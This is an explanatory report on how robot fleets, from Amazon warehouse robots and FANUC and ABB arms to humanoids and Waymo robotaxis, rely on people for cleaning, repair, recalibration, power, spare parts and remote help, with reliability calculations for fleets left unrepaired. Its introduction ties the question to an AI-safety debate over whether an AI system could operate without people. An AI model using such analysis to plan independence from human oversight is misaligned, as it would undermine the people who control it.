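# How robot fleets depend on people for maintenance, repair, energy and spare parts

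## What a robot fleet needs from people

A robot fleet is a group of robots, vehicles or drones that one organisation operates, services and supplies together. The largest belongs to Amazon, which runs more than a million robots in its warehouses alongside more than 1.5 million employees, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Other fleets weld car bodies, carry passengers or fly parcels. The machines do this work automatically, but people still clean and repair them, free them when they get stuck, and supply them with electricity and spare parts.

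Anyone who pays for a warehouse has reason to care how much of this labour a robot fleet needs and how quickly the fleet would deteriorate without it. The answers also bear on a dispute in AI safety about whether an AI system could ever do without people, since such a system would need machines that keep working.

So far, more robots have required more people to maintain them. Amazon expects its most robotic sites to need 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering. The company also claims that its number of robot maintenance technicians has risen by over 30%, according to the newspaper Jawa Pos (*Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang*, 2026). Neither percentage gives the number of technicians per robot, which would be more useful.

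### One warehouse robot's week

Proteus is a 7.8-inch-tall Amazon robot that drives under a wheeled cart of packages, lifts it and carries it towards the trucks. According to Amazon's promotional account, it works two shifts a day of about ten hours each and backs into a charging dock for about 15 minutes every two hours or so. It therefore charges roughly nine times a day, without anyone having to touch it.

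The robot depends on people for everything else. Employees called floor monitors clear stray objects and spills out of its way. A maintenance team looks after its mechanics and software, and every 13 weeks technicians take the robot apart, clean its cameras, sensors and wheels, run diagnostic tests and replace faulty parts. One of the technicians says that without someone to change the wheels, the robot "wouldn't be able to move".

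Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Shelf Carrier User Guide* (2023) gives a more detailed schedule of the smaller jobs for a comparable robot that carries shelves. Once a week, somebody must wipe its covers and wheels, remove anything tangled in the wheels, swab the proximity sensors and clean the optics of the laser scanners. An operator also tests the brakes by switching the robot off, disconnecting the battery and trying to push the robot by hand. Monthly work includes sanding the charging pads clean. The wheels must be checked every six months, and after fitting new drive wheels the operator has to recalibrate the robot's motion sensor.

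The guide lists the symptoms of neglect next to each task, and most of them are gradual. A robot with dirty or scratched scanners stops for no apparent reason or steers around obstacles that do not exist. Worn wheels make it swerve and lose track of its position, and dirty pads make charging less reliable.

Robot fleets also need people when a robot gets stuck. Stinson (2019) described how this happens to the shelf-carrying robots on Amazon's fenced floors in *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers*, a thesis written with Amazon's robotics division. Thin elastic bands hold the goods on the moving shelves, and items often slip out. Robots sometimes break down from hardware and software faults, but more often because they run over a fallen item or because dirt hides the floor barcodes they steer by. An employee finds the spot on a tablet, closes off a large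 area so that no robot drives through it, and then walks in.

Workers who enter the floor to clear a problem can disrupt the other robots. Stinson describes two employees who entered from opposite sides and met in the middle, which cut the floor in half and trapped robots on either side. In *Floor entry task prioritization for highly automated fulfillment centers*, Amlani (2020) built a tool that advised workers which obstructions to leave for later. In a trial, the share of obstructions cleared outside operating hours tripled, but the trial was too small to show a statistically significant gain in output.

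Robot fleets outside Amazon also depend on people for such jobs. According to *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems* (2020), most problems on a robotic warehouse floor, from malfunctions to fallen goods, need human attention. Some stoppages affect more than one robot. Fortune (2024) reported that journalists who came to tour an Amazon warehouse outside Nashville had to wait while staff fixed a robotic system that was down.

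Robots drive to the charger by themselves, but a long power cut would leave work for people even after the power came back. Mobile Industrial Robots warns that a battery left too long without charge can suffer damaged cells or shut down permanently. In milder cases, somebody has to unplug the battery, wait 30 seconds and plug it in again.

Spare parts come entirely from outside the fleet. The same guide permits only approved spares, and it sets replacement dates even for parts that still seem sound. Encoders in the lifting unit, which are sensors that track its movement, are due for replacement after six years, and brakes and laser scanners after 20 years.

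### The vocabulary of reliability

Some of this work, such as the 13-week service and the weekly swabbing, is *preventive maintenance*, which means servicing on a schedule, before anything breaks. An *intervention* is any human action, remote or by hand, that lets a stopped robot continue. Picking a shampoo bottle out of a robot's path is an intervention, even though nothing on the robot is broken.

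*Mean time between failures* (MTBF) is the total operating hours of a group of machines divided by the number of failures in those hours. If a hundred robots each run for 50 hours and five of them break down, the MTBF is 5,000 / 5 = 1,000 hours, even though no robot ran for more than 50. People often misread this rate as a lifespan. The entry *mean operating time between failures* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, restricts the term to repairable items. For items that can't be repaired, engineers use *mean time to failure*.

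*Mean time to repair* (MTTR) is the average time from a machine's failure until it works again. Here it includes both the wait for a technician and the repair itself.

*Availability* is the share of time a machine is able to work. Over a long period a robot goes through the same cycle again and again, on average one MTBF of running and then one MTTR of standing still, so

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

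According to Electropedia's entry on availability, the figure depends on the maintenance and support provided as well as on the machine. A robot's 99% availability therefore describes the robot and its repair crew together. A related measure, defined in Electropedia's *operational availability* (2015), counts downtime from failures and the associated delays but excludes external causes. On a natural reading, a fleet shut down by a grid failure could still have a perfect score.

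### Moving, working and replacing

Availability answers only one question, whether a machine can keep moving. People often take the answer for something more.

A robot that keeps running may not keep doing useful work. On the floors Stinson studied, robots could keep driving when a blocked lane forced them to take detours, but workers at the edge of the floor stood idle because they had no shelves to pick from. Stinson simulated four warehouses, first with clear floors and then with obstructions taken from real records. The types of floor cell that the obstructions blocked were among the best predictors of lost output.

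*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run with 96 robots. Faults took up only 1.3% of the robot-hours, but that low rate did not mean nearly all the robots were working, since an average of just 65 were carrying out a task at any moment outside the lunch break.

The same confusion appears in public claims. Amazon has said that robots help complete 75% of its customer orders, but BTW Media points out that this figure doesn't measure autonomy, because a person may still pick, check and pack each of those orders. BTW Media proposes counting interventions per task and minutes of human labour instead, which seems right for this report too.

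A fleet also needs a supply of new robots. If each robot lasts ten years before it is beyond repair, a fleet of a thousand needs about a hundred new robots a year to stay the same size, however good its technicians are. Amazon gets its new robots from factories and is building more factories in Texas and Indiana, as Infobae reports. The robots in its warehouses don't help make motors or batteries. *Closure* is the engineering term for the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make or gather for itself. A warehouse fleet can have a closure of practically zero even when its availability is excellent.

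### A thousand robots with repair

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots runs round the clock, with a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours and a mean time to repair of two hours. These figures are illustrative, and real failure rates vary a good deal between machines. Availability is 1,000 / 1,002, or 99.8%, so on average two robots are out of action at any time. To a manager, such a fleet can seem to need almost no people.

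If each of a thousand robots fails about once per thousand hours, the fleet averages one failure an hour, day and night. If each repair takes one technician two hours, an average of two technicians are busy at any time. That adds up to 336 hours of skilled labour in a 168-hour week. At 40 hours per person, the fleet needs 8.4 full-time jobs' worth of work, or about nine technicians.

Nine technicians is the minimum, because failures do not arrive at regular intervals. With exactly two technicians on shift, several failures close together would leave a backlog that they could hardly ever clear. If repair times also vary at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of a little under an hour with three on shift, and keeping three on shift round the clock takes about 13 jobs. Preventive maintenance would add to this. On Proteus's 13-week cycle, 77 of the thousand robots would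 be due for service every week, which would take two more people, assuming an hour per robot.

### A thousand robots without repair

Now let all repair stop. That rules out cannibalisation as well (keeping some machines running with parts from others), since this too takes hands. Assume that failures strike at random, so that a robot which has run for a month is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that started this morning. Each hour, then, one in a thousand of the robots still working drops out, and the number left after a time t is

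N(t) = N0 · exp(−t / MTBF),

where N0 is the number at the start. It is the textbook survival formula, which U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* writes as R(t) = e^(−λt), multiplied by the size of the fleet. The failure rate λ is one divided by the mean time to failure, as NIST, the American standards institute, explains. (With nobody left to repair anything, mean time to failure is strictly the right term, but at a constant failure rate the two numbers coincide.)

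Half the fleet has stopped after 693 hours, or 29 days. After 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks, about 37% of the robots are still running. The last robot stops after about ten months on average.

Availability gives no warning of any of this. Imagine a second fleet whose robots stop every 100 hours, but where a person gets each one going again in 12 minutes. Its availability is 100 / 100.2, which is again 99.8%. Without people the two fleets part company within days:

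| Time without any human action | Still working, MTBF 1,000 hours | Still working, MTBF 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 845 | 186 |
| 2 weeks | 715 | 35 |
| 4 weeks | 511 | 1 |
| 6 weeks | 365 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 133 | 0 |

The second fleet is probably more realistic for a warehouse floor, where many stoppages are trivial. A fallen box that takes a few minutes to remove stops a robot for good if nobody comes, even if an engineer would not have logged it as a failure. For an unattended fleet, the formula should therefore use the mean time between interventions of every kind.

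### Why real machines depart from the curve

HBK, a vendor of engineering test equipment and software, complains that practitioners still widely assume a constant failure rate, without support, because it keeps the equations simple. A machine's failure rate often follows a bathtub-shaped curve as the machine ages, starting high, staying flat for a long stretch and rising at the end. The exponential formula fits the flat stretch, where most systems spend most of their lives, according to NIST.

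The failure rate starts high because of early faults, such as bad solder joints and loose connectors. McGraw Hill's textbook glossary gives the usual name for this stage, "infant mortality". A fleet with many new robots would shrink faster than the curve in its first weeks and more slowly once the faulty ones had failed.

Parts that wear out, such as wheels, bearings and batteries, rarely fail when new and then fail at similar ages. Suppose the thousand robots still last 1,000 hours on average, but their lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 hours. After 700 hours, 999 of them would still be running, compared with 497 under the exponential formula. After 1,300 hours, one would still be running, compared with 273. The average life is the same in both cases, so the MTBF alone is not enough to distinguish the two fleets.

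The failure rate also depends on upkeep by the people who have just left. Operators measure MTBF while lenses are clean, charging pads are sanded and the floor is swept. Once the cleaning stops, the failure rate should begin to climb, and the formula will be too optimistic because it assumes a constant rate. Idleness offsets this slightly, because MTBF counts operating hours and a robot with no orders to fill wears out its wheels more slowly.

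Failures with a shared cause undermine the calculation most, because it treats each robot's failure as independent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a run in which a host computer ran out of memory and four robots stopped within two minutes of each other. Stinson reports that robots drive through a spill and track it around the floor until several of them fail. All the robots, shelves and stations on such a floor also depend on a Wi-Fi link to the same servers, and the chargers need mains electricity, which the curve assumes is available. Independent faults take months to stop a thousand robots, but a failed server or power line could stop them all in an afternoon, with most still in working order.

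## Wear, servicing and breakdowns

Robots mostly break down for ordinary mechanical and electrical reasons, and the best records of these breakdowns are for industrial arms. The Japanese manufacturer FANUC sells an arm called the M-20iD, which weighs 250 kg, has six joints and welds or moves parts of up to 35 kg. FANUC's *Robot ARC Mate 120+D, Robot M-20+D Operator's Manual* (2019) covers the arm's typical faults, when it needs servicing and how long each job should take.

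### What wears out

Each joint has an electric motor and a reducer, a compact gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Grease or oil keeps the metal surfaces inside the reducer apart. The bearings can shed metal as they turn, and the debris does permanent damage unless somebody changes the oil, according to *Data-based robot maintenance*, a promotional article by ABB, another large robot maker. ABB calls these gears the most expensive mechanical parts of a robot. FANUC warns that old grease also leads to fretting, a kind of fatigue damage on gear teeth and bearing surfaces. A collision or an excessive load can ruin the same surfaces much sooner.

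Seals hold the lubricant in. Dust scratches their edges, while heat and rapid back-and-forth movement raise the pressure behind them until oil seeps out. Running short of oil can wreck a gearbox's gears. If oil gets into the motor, it can also make the brake slip. The brake holds the joint in place while the motor is off, so if it slips, the arm sinks under its own weight. Brake shoes wear out even without a leak, and FANUC's remedy for a worn shoe is to replace the motor.

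The cables in a robot arm's joints bend with every movement. A damaged wire may lose contact, and make the arm shake, only in certain postures. FANUC rates its optional conduit for gripper cables at 1.2 million cycles or two years, whichever comes first. An arm that completes a cycle every 30 seconds, day and night, reaches 1.2 million cycles in 10,000 hours, or just under 14 months.

Smaller parts also cause trouble. Collisions loosen bolts, connectors work loose, and dust builds up in the ventilation of the controller, the cabinet of electronics that drives the arm. Motors overheat in hot or badly ventilated surroundings. On welding robots, drops of molten metal called spatter collect around the torch. If the layer gets thick enough, welding current can leak into the arm and may damage a motor or melt the cable jackets.

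Different faults often produce the same symptom. An arm may vibrate because of a loose floor bolt, a heavy load, a damaged reducer, a breaking cable or electrical noise from an adjacent machine. FANUC says overlapping causes can make the source hard to find. It essentially advises a process of elimination, in which the technician moves one joint at a time, shakes the cable while the arm is at rest to see whether an alarm appears, and replaces the motor if necessary. Planners cannot set a fixed time for this work in a service schedule.

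### One arm's service schedule

FANUC's schedule assumes 3,840 hours of work a year, which is about 16 hours a day for 240 days. Most of the jobs are short:

| Interval | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (960 h) | Look for damage and water, clean the controller's ventilation | 0.4 h |
| 1 year (3,840 h) | Check cables, connectors and stops, tighten bolts, remove dust and spatter, replace the arm's backup batteries | 2.8 h |
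| 2 years (7,680 h) | Replace the welding cable and the cable conduit, on arms that have them | 5 h |
| 3 years (11,520 h) | Replace the grease and oil in every gearbox | 2.5 h |
| 4 years (15,360 h) | Replace the arm's internal cables and the controller's batteries | 4.1 h |
| 8 years (30,720 h) | Overhaul | no time given |

These jobs add up to about 44 hours over the eight years before the overhaul, or 59 hours for a welding arm with the optional conduit. That is 1.4 to 1.9 hours of work per thousand hours of operation. Both totals leave out daily checks, breakdowns and the overhaul itself.

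Changing a robot arm's grease is fiddly. For each of the three largest joints, a technician moves the arm into a set posture, cuts the power and removes the bolts from the grease inlet and outlet. The technician then works a hand pump about once every two seconds until the new grease has pushed out the old. Hot grease can spurt from the outlet, so FANUC recommends a bag to catch it, and gloves and a face shield if necessary. The joint must then swing back and forth for more than ten minutes with both holes open, because trapped pressure would damage the seal. The six joints together take just over four litres of grease and oil, and FANUC specifies the product for each.

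Futrell (2024), in *Maintenance and Troubleshooting for 6-Axis Robot Arms*, explains that an arm running twice the assumed hours needs service twice as often. An arm running round the clock, 8,760 hours a year, would be due for new oil after 16 months and for an overhaul after three and a half years. Compressed-air tools can need attention even sooner. The optional unit that feeds oil mist into the M-20iD's air supply runs dry in 10 to 20 days.

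ABB sets longer intervals for its IRB 6700, a much bigger arm that weighs about 1.25 tonnes and carries 150 to 300 kg. The figures below are from ABB's *Product manual* (2023) and Svanström's *IRB 6700* (2014), a presentation by the ABB manager responsible for the product.

| Item | FANUC M-20iD | ABB IRB 6700 |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox grease and oil | 11,520 h | 20,000 h |
| Backup batteries in the arm | 1 year | 4 years on three shifts |
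| Cables inside the arm | 15,360 h | 40,000 h, or 20,000 h in extreme use |
| Overhaul | 30,720 h | about 40,000 h |

Some of the difference comes from better design. The previous ABB model needed its first oil change after 6,000 hours and new batteries after about two years, according to Svanström. Other kinds of robot still need frequent attention. Schneider Electric's *Maintenance Plan* for robots with parallel linkages requires a visual check and cleaning every week or 150 hours, and a check of bolted connections every three months or 1,000 hours.

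A robot arm can keep running after it misses a service. ABB notes that its inspection intervals don't specify how long a component will last, and that expected life varies greatly with how hard the robot runs. For example, the table shows that ABB expects a cable harness to last 40,000 hours in most material handling but only 20,000 on a robot that feeds a press.

ABB's *IRB 6700*, a data sheet from 2013, gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 400,000 hours, or more than 45 years of continuous running. ABB expects the gearboxes to last only about 40,000 hours. Both figures can be right because MTBF describes a failure rate that holds only if technicians keep replacing worn parts. Among a thousand such arms, it would mean one failure every 400 hours, or about every 17 days. The manufacturer calculated the figure rather than taking it from field records, and Svanström applies it to the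 arm alone, so a broken gripper or controller would presumably not count.

### Recalibration after a repair

A repaired arm can be mechanically sound but still unable to work if its controller has the wrong positions for its joints. The controller calculates each position from an encoder, a sensor that counts the motor's turns and measures its angle within the current turn. FANUC calls the procedure that matches these readings to the real joint angles *mastering*. The factory does it before delivery, and FANUC requires technicians to repeat it after they replace a motor, encoder, reducer or cable, or after the backup batteries have run flat.

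If one joint is a tenth of a degree out, a tool two metres away from it misses its target by 3.5 mm. By comparison, ABB's data sheet lists the IRB 6700's repeatability, or how closely it returns to the same point, as 0.04 to 0.06 mm. FANUC describes a badly mastered robot as "very dangerous" because it may move unexpectedly. A joint that has gone one full turn too far can also damage the cables inside the arm.

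How much work mastering takes depends on what the controller has lost. If it has lost only the count of turns, a technician drives the arm to a previously recorded reference position, and the controller recovers the rest from the angle within the turn. This doesn't work with a new encoder. In that case, the technician can line up marks on each joint by eye, but FANUC considers that too inaccurate for anything except a quick fix. The factory method uses a special fixture, and FANUC tells owners to contact its local representative for this.

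The M-20iD can lose its calibration if its backup batteries run down or are changed incorrectly. Four ordinary C cells in its base preserve the position data while the controller is off. A technician has to change them with the power on, because removing them with the power off erases the data. The data is also lost if the batteries run down to zero volts while the controller has no power. An arm with flat batteries may therefore work normally until the next power cut, and then need a person with the right training to restore the calibration.

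In a comment under Futrell's article, a reader describes taking over a laboratory with four FANUC robots that had gone two years without maintenance. The batteries in the arms and controllers were all dead, and every robot needed mastering again.

### A day of faults among 96 robots

Service manuals show which problems manufacturers expect. Records of actual problems across a whole fleet are rarer, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* contains one of the few that give times and causes. It covers a training run in which 96 two-armed robots practised packing phones. The run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour off for lunch, which makes 6.88 hours, or 660 robot-hours.

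In that time, 22 of the 96 robots had a total of 30 fault incidents. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault and nine with a hardware fault (chassis, joints, battery or sensors). In the other two, the robot was not ready, for instance because it was off. The rate was one incident per 22 robot-hours and one hardware incident per 73 robot-hours.

The paper's main figure is one fault every 22 minutes across the fleet. This counts incidents that began within two minutes of each other as one event, giving 19 events (it is a coincidence that there were also 19 computing and network incidents). Counting every incident separately gives one about every 14 minutes.

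Stoppages from computing and network faults lasted a median of 15 minutes and those from hardware faults a median of eight, although one hardware fault took 72 minutes. The 30 incidents averaged about 17 minutes each and added up to 8.3 lost robot-hours, the 1.3% loss mentioned earlier.

Software handled part of the recovery. When a program controlling one robot failed, the training system restarted that program and left the other robots alone. This matters more as a fleet grows. If every fault forced a restart of all the robots, the share of time left for work would be

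A = 1 / (1 + N·λ·t),

where N is the number of robots, λ is the rate of fault events per robot and t is the time a restart takes. With the measured rate of 0.0288 events per robot-hour and a five-minute restart, 96 robots would lose almost a fifth of their time, and 1,024 robots would lose 71%. Restarting only the affected robot keeps the expected loss at 1.3% for a fleet of any size, provided that the fault rate stays the same. The calculation leaves out failures of the shared link or the cloud computers, which would stop everything.

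Restarting a program doesn't fix a broken joint. If every hardware fault in this fleet stopped a robot for good, half the robots would be out of action after 51 hours, according to the exponential formula. This estimate is rough because it rests on only nine incidents, and the true average interval between faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 160 robot-hours. All nine incidents occurred on the same six robots, which suggests a few bad machines, and a fault that lasts eight minutes probably needs no new parts. On the other hand, the run covered one working day, which is far too short for gears or cables to wear out.

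Operators also reset the workspace between attempts at the task, far more often than they fixed faults. The fleet completed 9,834 attempts, or about 15 per robot-hour, compared with one fault per 22 robot-hours.

### Humanoids have a much shorter record

According to Svanström, ABB designed the IRB 6700 after 15 years of production and 30,000 units, and after studying every failure report on the previous model. No humanoid has a comparable history. A humanoid also has more parts that can fail, since it usually has many more joints than an arm bolted to the floor and carries its own battery.

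Most of the published evidence consists of success rates reported by the companies themselves. The Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi claims that its humanoid feeds nuts to a car production line with 98% success, against about 99% for people. In March the rate was 90.2% over a three-hour run, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). At the March pace of one cycle every 76 seconds, 98% success would mean roughly one failure an hour. Chip.pl notes that Xiaomi hasn't disclosed how many human interventions the robot needed, how long errors took to clear or how often it needed service. Those figures would be far more useful to a maintenance manager than the success rate.

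Another company claim is weaker than it looks. About a dozen humanoids from Leju Robotics move parts at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that after a year they had run for around 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts. It also reports that their mean time between failures has "met required standards", but gives no figure.

The 1,000 hours are almost certainly the total for all the robots. One loading cycle takes 35 to 40 seconds, so 60,000 parts need about 600 hours of work. A dozen robots running 1,000 hours each would have handled far more parts than that. Each robot would then have run for about 80 hours in a year, whereas the FANUC arm is due for its first oil change after 11,520 hours. Even if none of Leju's robots had failed, 1,000 hours would show only, with 95% confidence, that the mean time between failures exceeds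 about 330 hours.

Hands and joints are recurring weaknesses. UBTech, another Chinese company, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that somebody has to swap the robot's hands or tools when the task changes, and that continuous factory work will demand more durable joints. UBTech's engineers are working on a hand that can do several jobs, which would remove one reason for people to step in but would also put more moving parts at the end of the arm, where knocks are likely.

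The evidence on Tesla's Optimus is more about its independence than its durability. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* cites reports, made after the robot was announced in 2021, that human involvement was still essential to its operation. In the same article, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says he expects businesses to face costly recalibration when they put humanoids to work.

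Humanoids could still become durable. Their software is improving quickly, and Xiaomi's failure rate, if the company's figures are right, fell almost fivefold in four months. Better software should also reduce collisions and overloads, which damage gears. But although engineers can correct a bad grasp in a software update, they find out how long a joint lasts mainly by running it. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* also notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory.

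Falling prices may matter as much as durability. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or roughly $23,000. At that price, an owner might throw away a worn robot instead of repairing it. A fleet run this way would need fewer technicians but depend more on the factories that make new robots.

### How many technicians a fleet needs

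Large operators, Amazon included, rarely publish their number of technicians per robot. The service data above at least allow some rough bounds.

Scheduled work on mature industrial arms takes very few people. By FANUC's service times, a thousand M-20iD arms without the welding options would need about 5,500 hours a year, or fewer than three full-time jobs. ABB claims its technicians inspect an IRB 6700 in 20 minutes once a year, so inspecting a thousand would take one person about two months. Oil changes, overhauls and breakdowns add to this work.

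Newer robots need many more people to maintain them. If a thousand robots lost time to faults at the same rate as the 96 in the training run, 12 or 13 would be down at any moment. Having one person attend to each of them day and night would take about 53 full-time workers for faults alone. This estimate is probably too high, since software cleared some of the faults and one technician can look after several stopped robots. But even a quarter of it would be several times the scheduled work on the arms.

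The work is also specialised, which headcounts don't show. FANUC doesn't let ordinary operators inside the safety fence, and only trained maintenance technicians may repair or adjust the robot. ABB's *Technical Ref Manual Lubrication Gearboxes* requires anyone who maintains or repairs ABB robots to have ABB training. The company scheduled one such course, *IRB 6700 Mechanical Maintenance*, in Shanghai for 20 to 24 September 2026. It has seven places and covers fine calibration and the replacement of motors, cables and gearboxes.

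A factory's own technicians can't always complete a repair. FANUC refers owners to its local representative for new motors and internal cables, and for any fault whose cause they can't find. Owners therefore also depend on a smaller group of specialists who work for the manufacturer and serve many factories.

### What predictive maintenance changes

On a fixed schedule, technicians service a busy robot as often as an idle one. *Predictive maintenance* uses measurements from each machine to estimate when a part is likely to fail, so that technicians can replace it shortly before then. ABB sells a version called condition-based maintenance, which it describes in *Data-based robot maintenance*. The robot's controller records measurements such as the torque and acceleration of each joint and the share of time the robot spends moving. ABB uses these records to find the hardest-worked robots in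 a fleet, then examines each of their joints.

According to ABB, fewer than 5% of the robots usually need action, so technicians could concentrate on fewer than 50 in a fleet of a thousand. The owner can also order an expensive gearbox before the old one fails, which avoids a long wait with the production line stopped. Both are savings in labour and downtime, although the 5% is a vendor's figure from an article meant to sell the service.

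The data covers only part of what goes wrong. ABB limits its health report to "some mechanical components" and refers to a statistical risk of failure. Torque readings are unlikely to reveal water on the arm, spatter around the torch or a connector starting to loosen. FANUC's technicians check for all three by eye or by hand. Some ABB motors also have a small window that a person must check for oil, which appears when the first of two seals has failed.

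Somebody also has to find out why a part is wearing. ABB gives the example of a badly written robot program that overloads a joint. A new gearbox will wear out just as fast unless someone corrects the program. ABB's own experts diagnose such problems and recommend what to do. AI systems may take over much of this analysis, since it is largely a matter of reading data and changing software. People or, as a later section discusses, robots would still have to change the oil and fit the gearbox.

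A fleet with nobody to service it would use failure forecasts mainly to decide when to slow down. ABB's figures for cable harnesses imply that gentler use can double a part's life, so software that detected an overloaded joint could delay its failure by cutting the robot's speed or load. The software could do little about a backup battery, which FANUC replaces after a year however much the robot has worked.

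## Exceptions that robots hand to people

A robot with no faults can still stop because it meets a situation its program can't handle, which engineers call an *exception*. A driverless car may reach a traffic light that has no power, or a warehouse arm may drop the parcel it was packing. A person on another continent can help the car by looking at a camera image and confirming that it may cross, but somebody at the warehouse has to pick up the parcel.

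### From detection to restart

The robot's software first has to detect that something has gone wrong. The simplest method is a timer. In Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a control model for two-armed robots, a simulated robot has 15 or 30 seconds for each task, and the software logs a failure when the time runs out.

A robot that calls for help only when a timer runs out can spend a long time reaching for a cup that has already fallen. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect failures from camera images in a system where a few people look after several robot arms. The software converts the images of an attempt in progress into a numerical summary and compares it with recordings of people guiding the robot through the same task. It calls a person if the attempt differs from every recording by more than successful attempts normally do. Its accuracy,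 averaged over failures caught and successes left alone, was nearly 95% across four tasks. In a further comparison on one of them, hanging a mug on a holder, accuracy was 80%, as the software missed 22% of failures and called a person unnecessarily in about 18% of successful attempts.

A shelf-carrying robot can wait for help where it stands, but a road vehicle first has to get out of traffic. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request for help went unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The robotaxi company Zoox gave him a similar assurance. Markey's office replied in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that this assumes the vehicle can reach the roadside without the guidance it was waiting for.

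Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, sends each request to any free agent certified for that type of question. The agent might check whether a car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car's software then decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, and the agent proposed that it rejoin the traffic. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach the American centres and 250 to reach those abroad, and the whole exchange usually takes seconds. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Markey's office.

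If advice doesn't work, somebody has to go to the robot. At Waymo, a senior group called the Event Response Team deals with collisions and the police and arranges towing. The robot can then restart if its surroundings are back in a state its program can handle. In ARMADA, the arm retraces its movements to a point before the mistake while a person puts the objects back. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a robot tips over a cup of marbles it was meant to pour and can't finish the task until somebody gathers them up.

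### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central weakness of handing exceptions to people in *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, she argued, yet they leave that operator every task they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be the hardest, and the operator comes to them out of practice, since manual skill fades when a machine does the routine work. People are also bad at watching the machine. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened.

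She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors looks misleadingly good because they learned the job by hand. Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers as remote assistants. But the job requires only an ordinary driving licence, so their successors may never have driven a truck.

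Some forms of remote assistance no longer require a person to watch the robots constantly. Waymo's agents respond to questions sent by the cars' software instead of monitoring the cars. ARMADA's failure detector similarly alerts a person when a robot arm needs help, whereas most earlier systems needed one full-time observer per robot.

Remote assistance has also partly solved the problem of keeping people in practice. An agent who serves dozens of cars sees the common questions repeatedly. For rarer events, Waymo uses simulations built from recordings of real ones, though a company can't rehearse events it has neither recorded nor imagined. Waymo also recertifies every agent every six months.

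No company has eliminated the hard cases, and a trained person can still get an easy one wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies Markey questioned had assured him their software would reject dangerous advice.

### How many people a fleet keeps busy

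The average number of people answering requests at any moment is

people busy = robots × requests per robot-hour × hours per request.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send one request every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet then sends 500 requests an hour, which take about 4.2 hours of work to answer. About four people are busy at any time, so one person can serve about 240 vehicles.

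As with repair technicians, a company needs more people on duty than the average workload would keep busy. The same queueing formula gives an average wait of 22 seconds with five people on duty and 5 seconds with six. Keeping six on duty round the clock requires about 25 full-time employees.

Bainbridge's argument applies to the last term of the formula. Software improvements remove the easy requests first, so the remaining ones should take longer on average. If the number of requests halves but each takes twice as long to answer, the fleet needs as many people as before.

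The formula also treats requests as independent. If some event made every vehicle need an answer after each five minutes of driving, keeping the whole fleet moving would take 100 people. The six on duty can give 720 answers an hour, and each answer allows five minutes of driving, so only about 60 vehicles would be moving at a time. The other 940 would be standing still, each waiting about 78 minutes for an answer. A 24-fold rise in the request rate would therefore make the wait nearly 900 times as long.

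### Waymo's remote staff

For years Waymo disclosed very little about the remote staff who assist its cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026 and questioned industry officials at a Senate hearing the next day. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified that some of its agents work in the Philippines. He declined to say how many remote staff the company has, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*.

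Thirteen days later, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides over 400,000 rides and drives over four million miles a week. About half of the agents are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to the company's letter to Markey.

That makes about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 294 full-time employees working 40 hours a week, or one for every ten vehicles. Each hour of an agent's time supports about 34 rides.

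These ratios don't measure how often the cars need help. Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret, and all seven companies refused to give it, according to Markey's office. Staffing caps the rate at roughly one answer for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives, or 8,400 answers an hour, if all 70 agents answer a question every 30 seconds without a break. The real rate is presumably well below that, because agents need slack and some handle collisions and calls from the police.

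Waymo keeps the number of requests confidential and argues that it would mislead people, because its cars send some requests when they could confidently proceed and resolve the vast majority before an agent replies. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the number of times a car needed the answer, which would be more informative and which Waymo also keeps confidential. Waymo does say that requests per mile have fallen materially.

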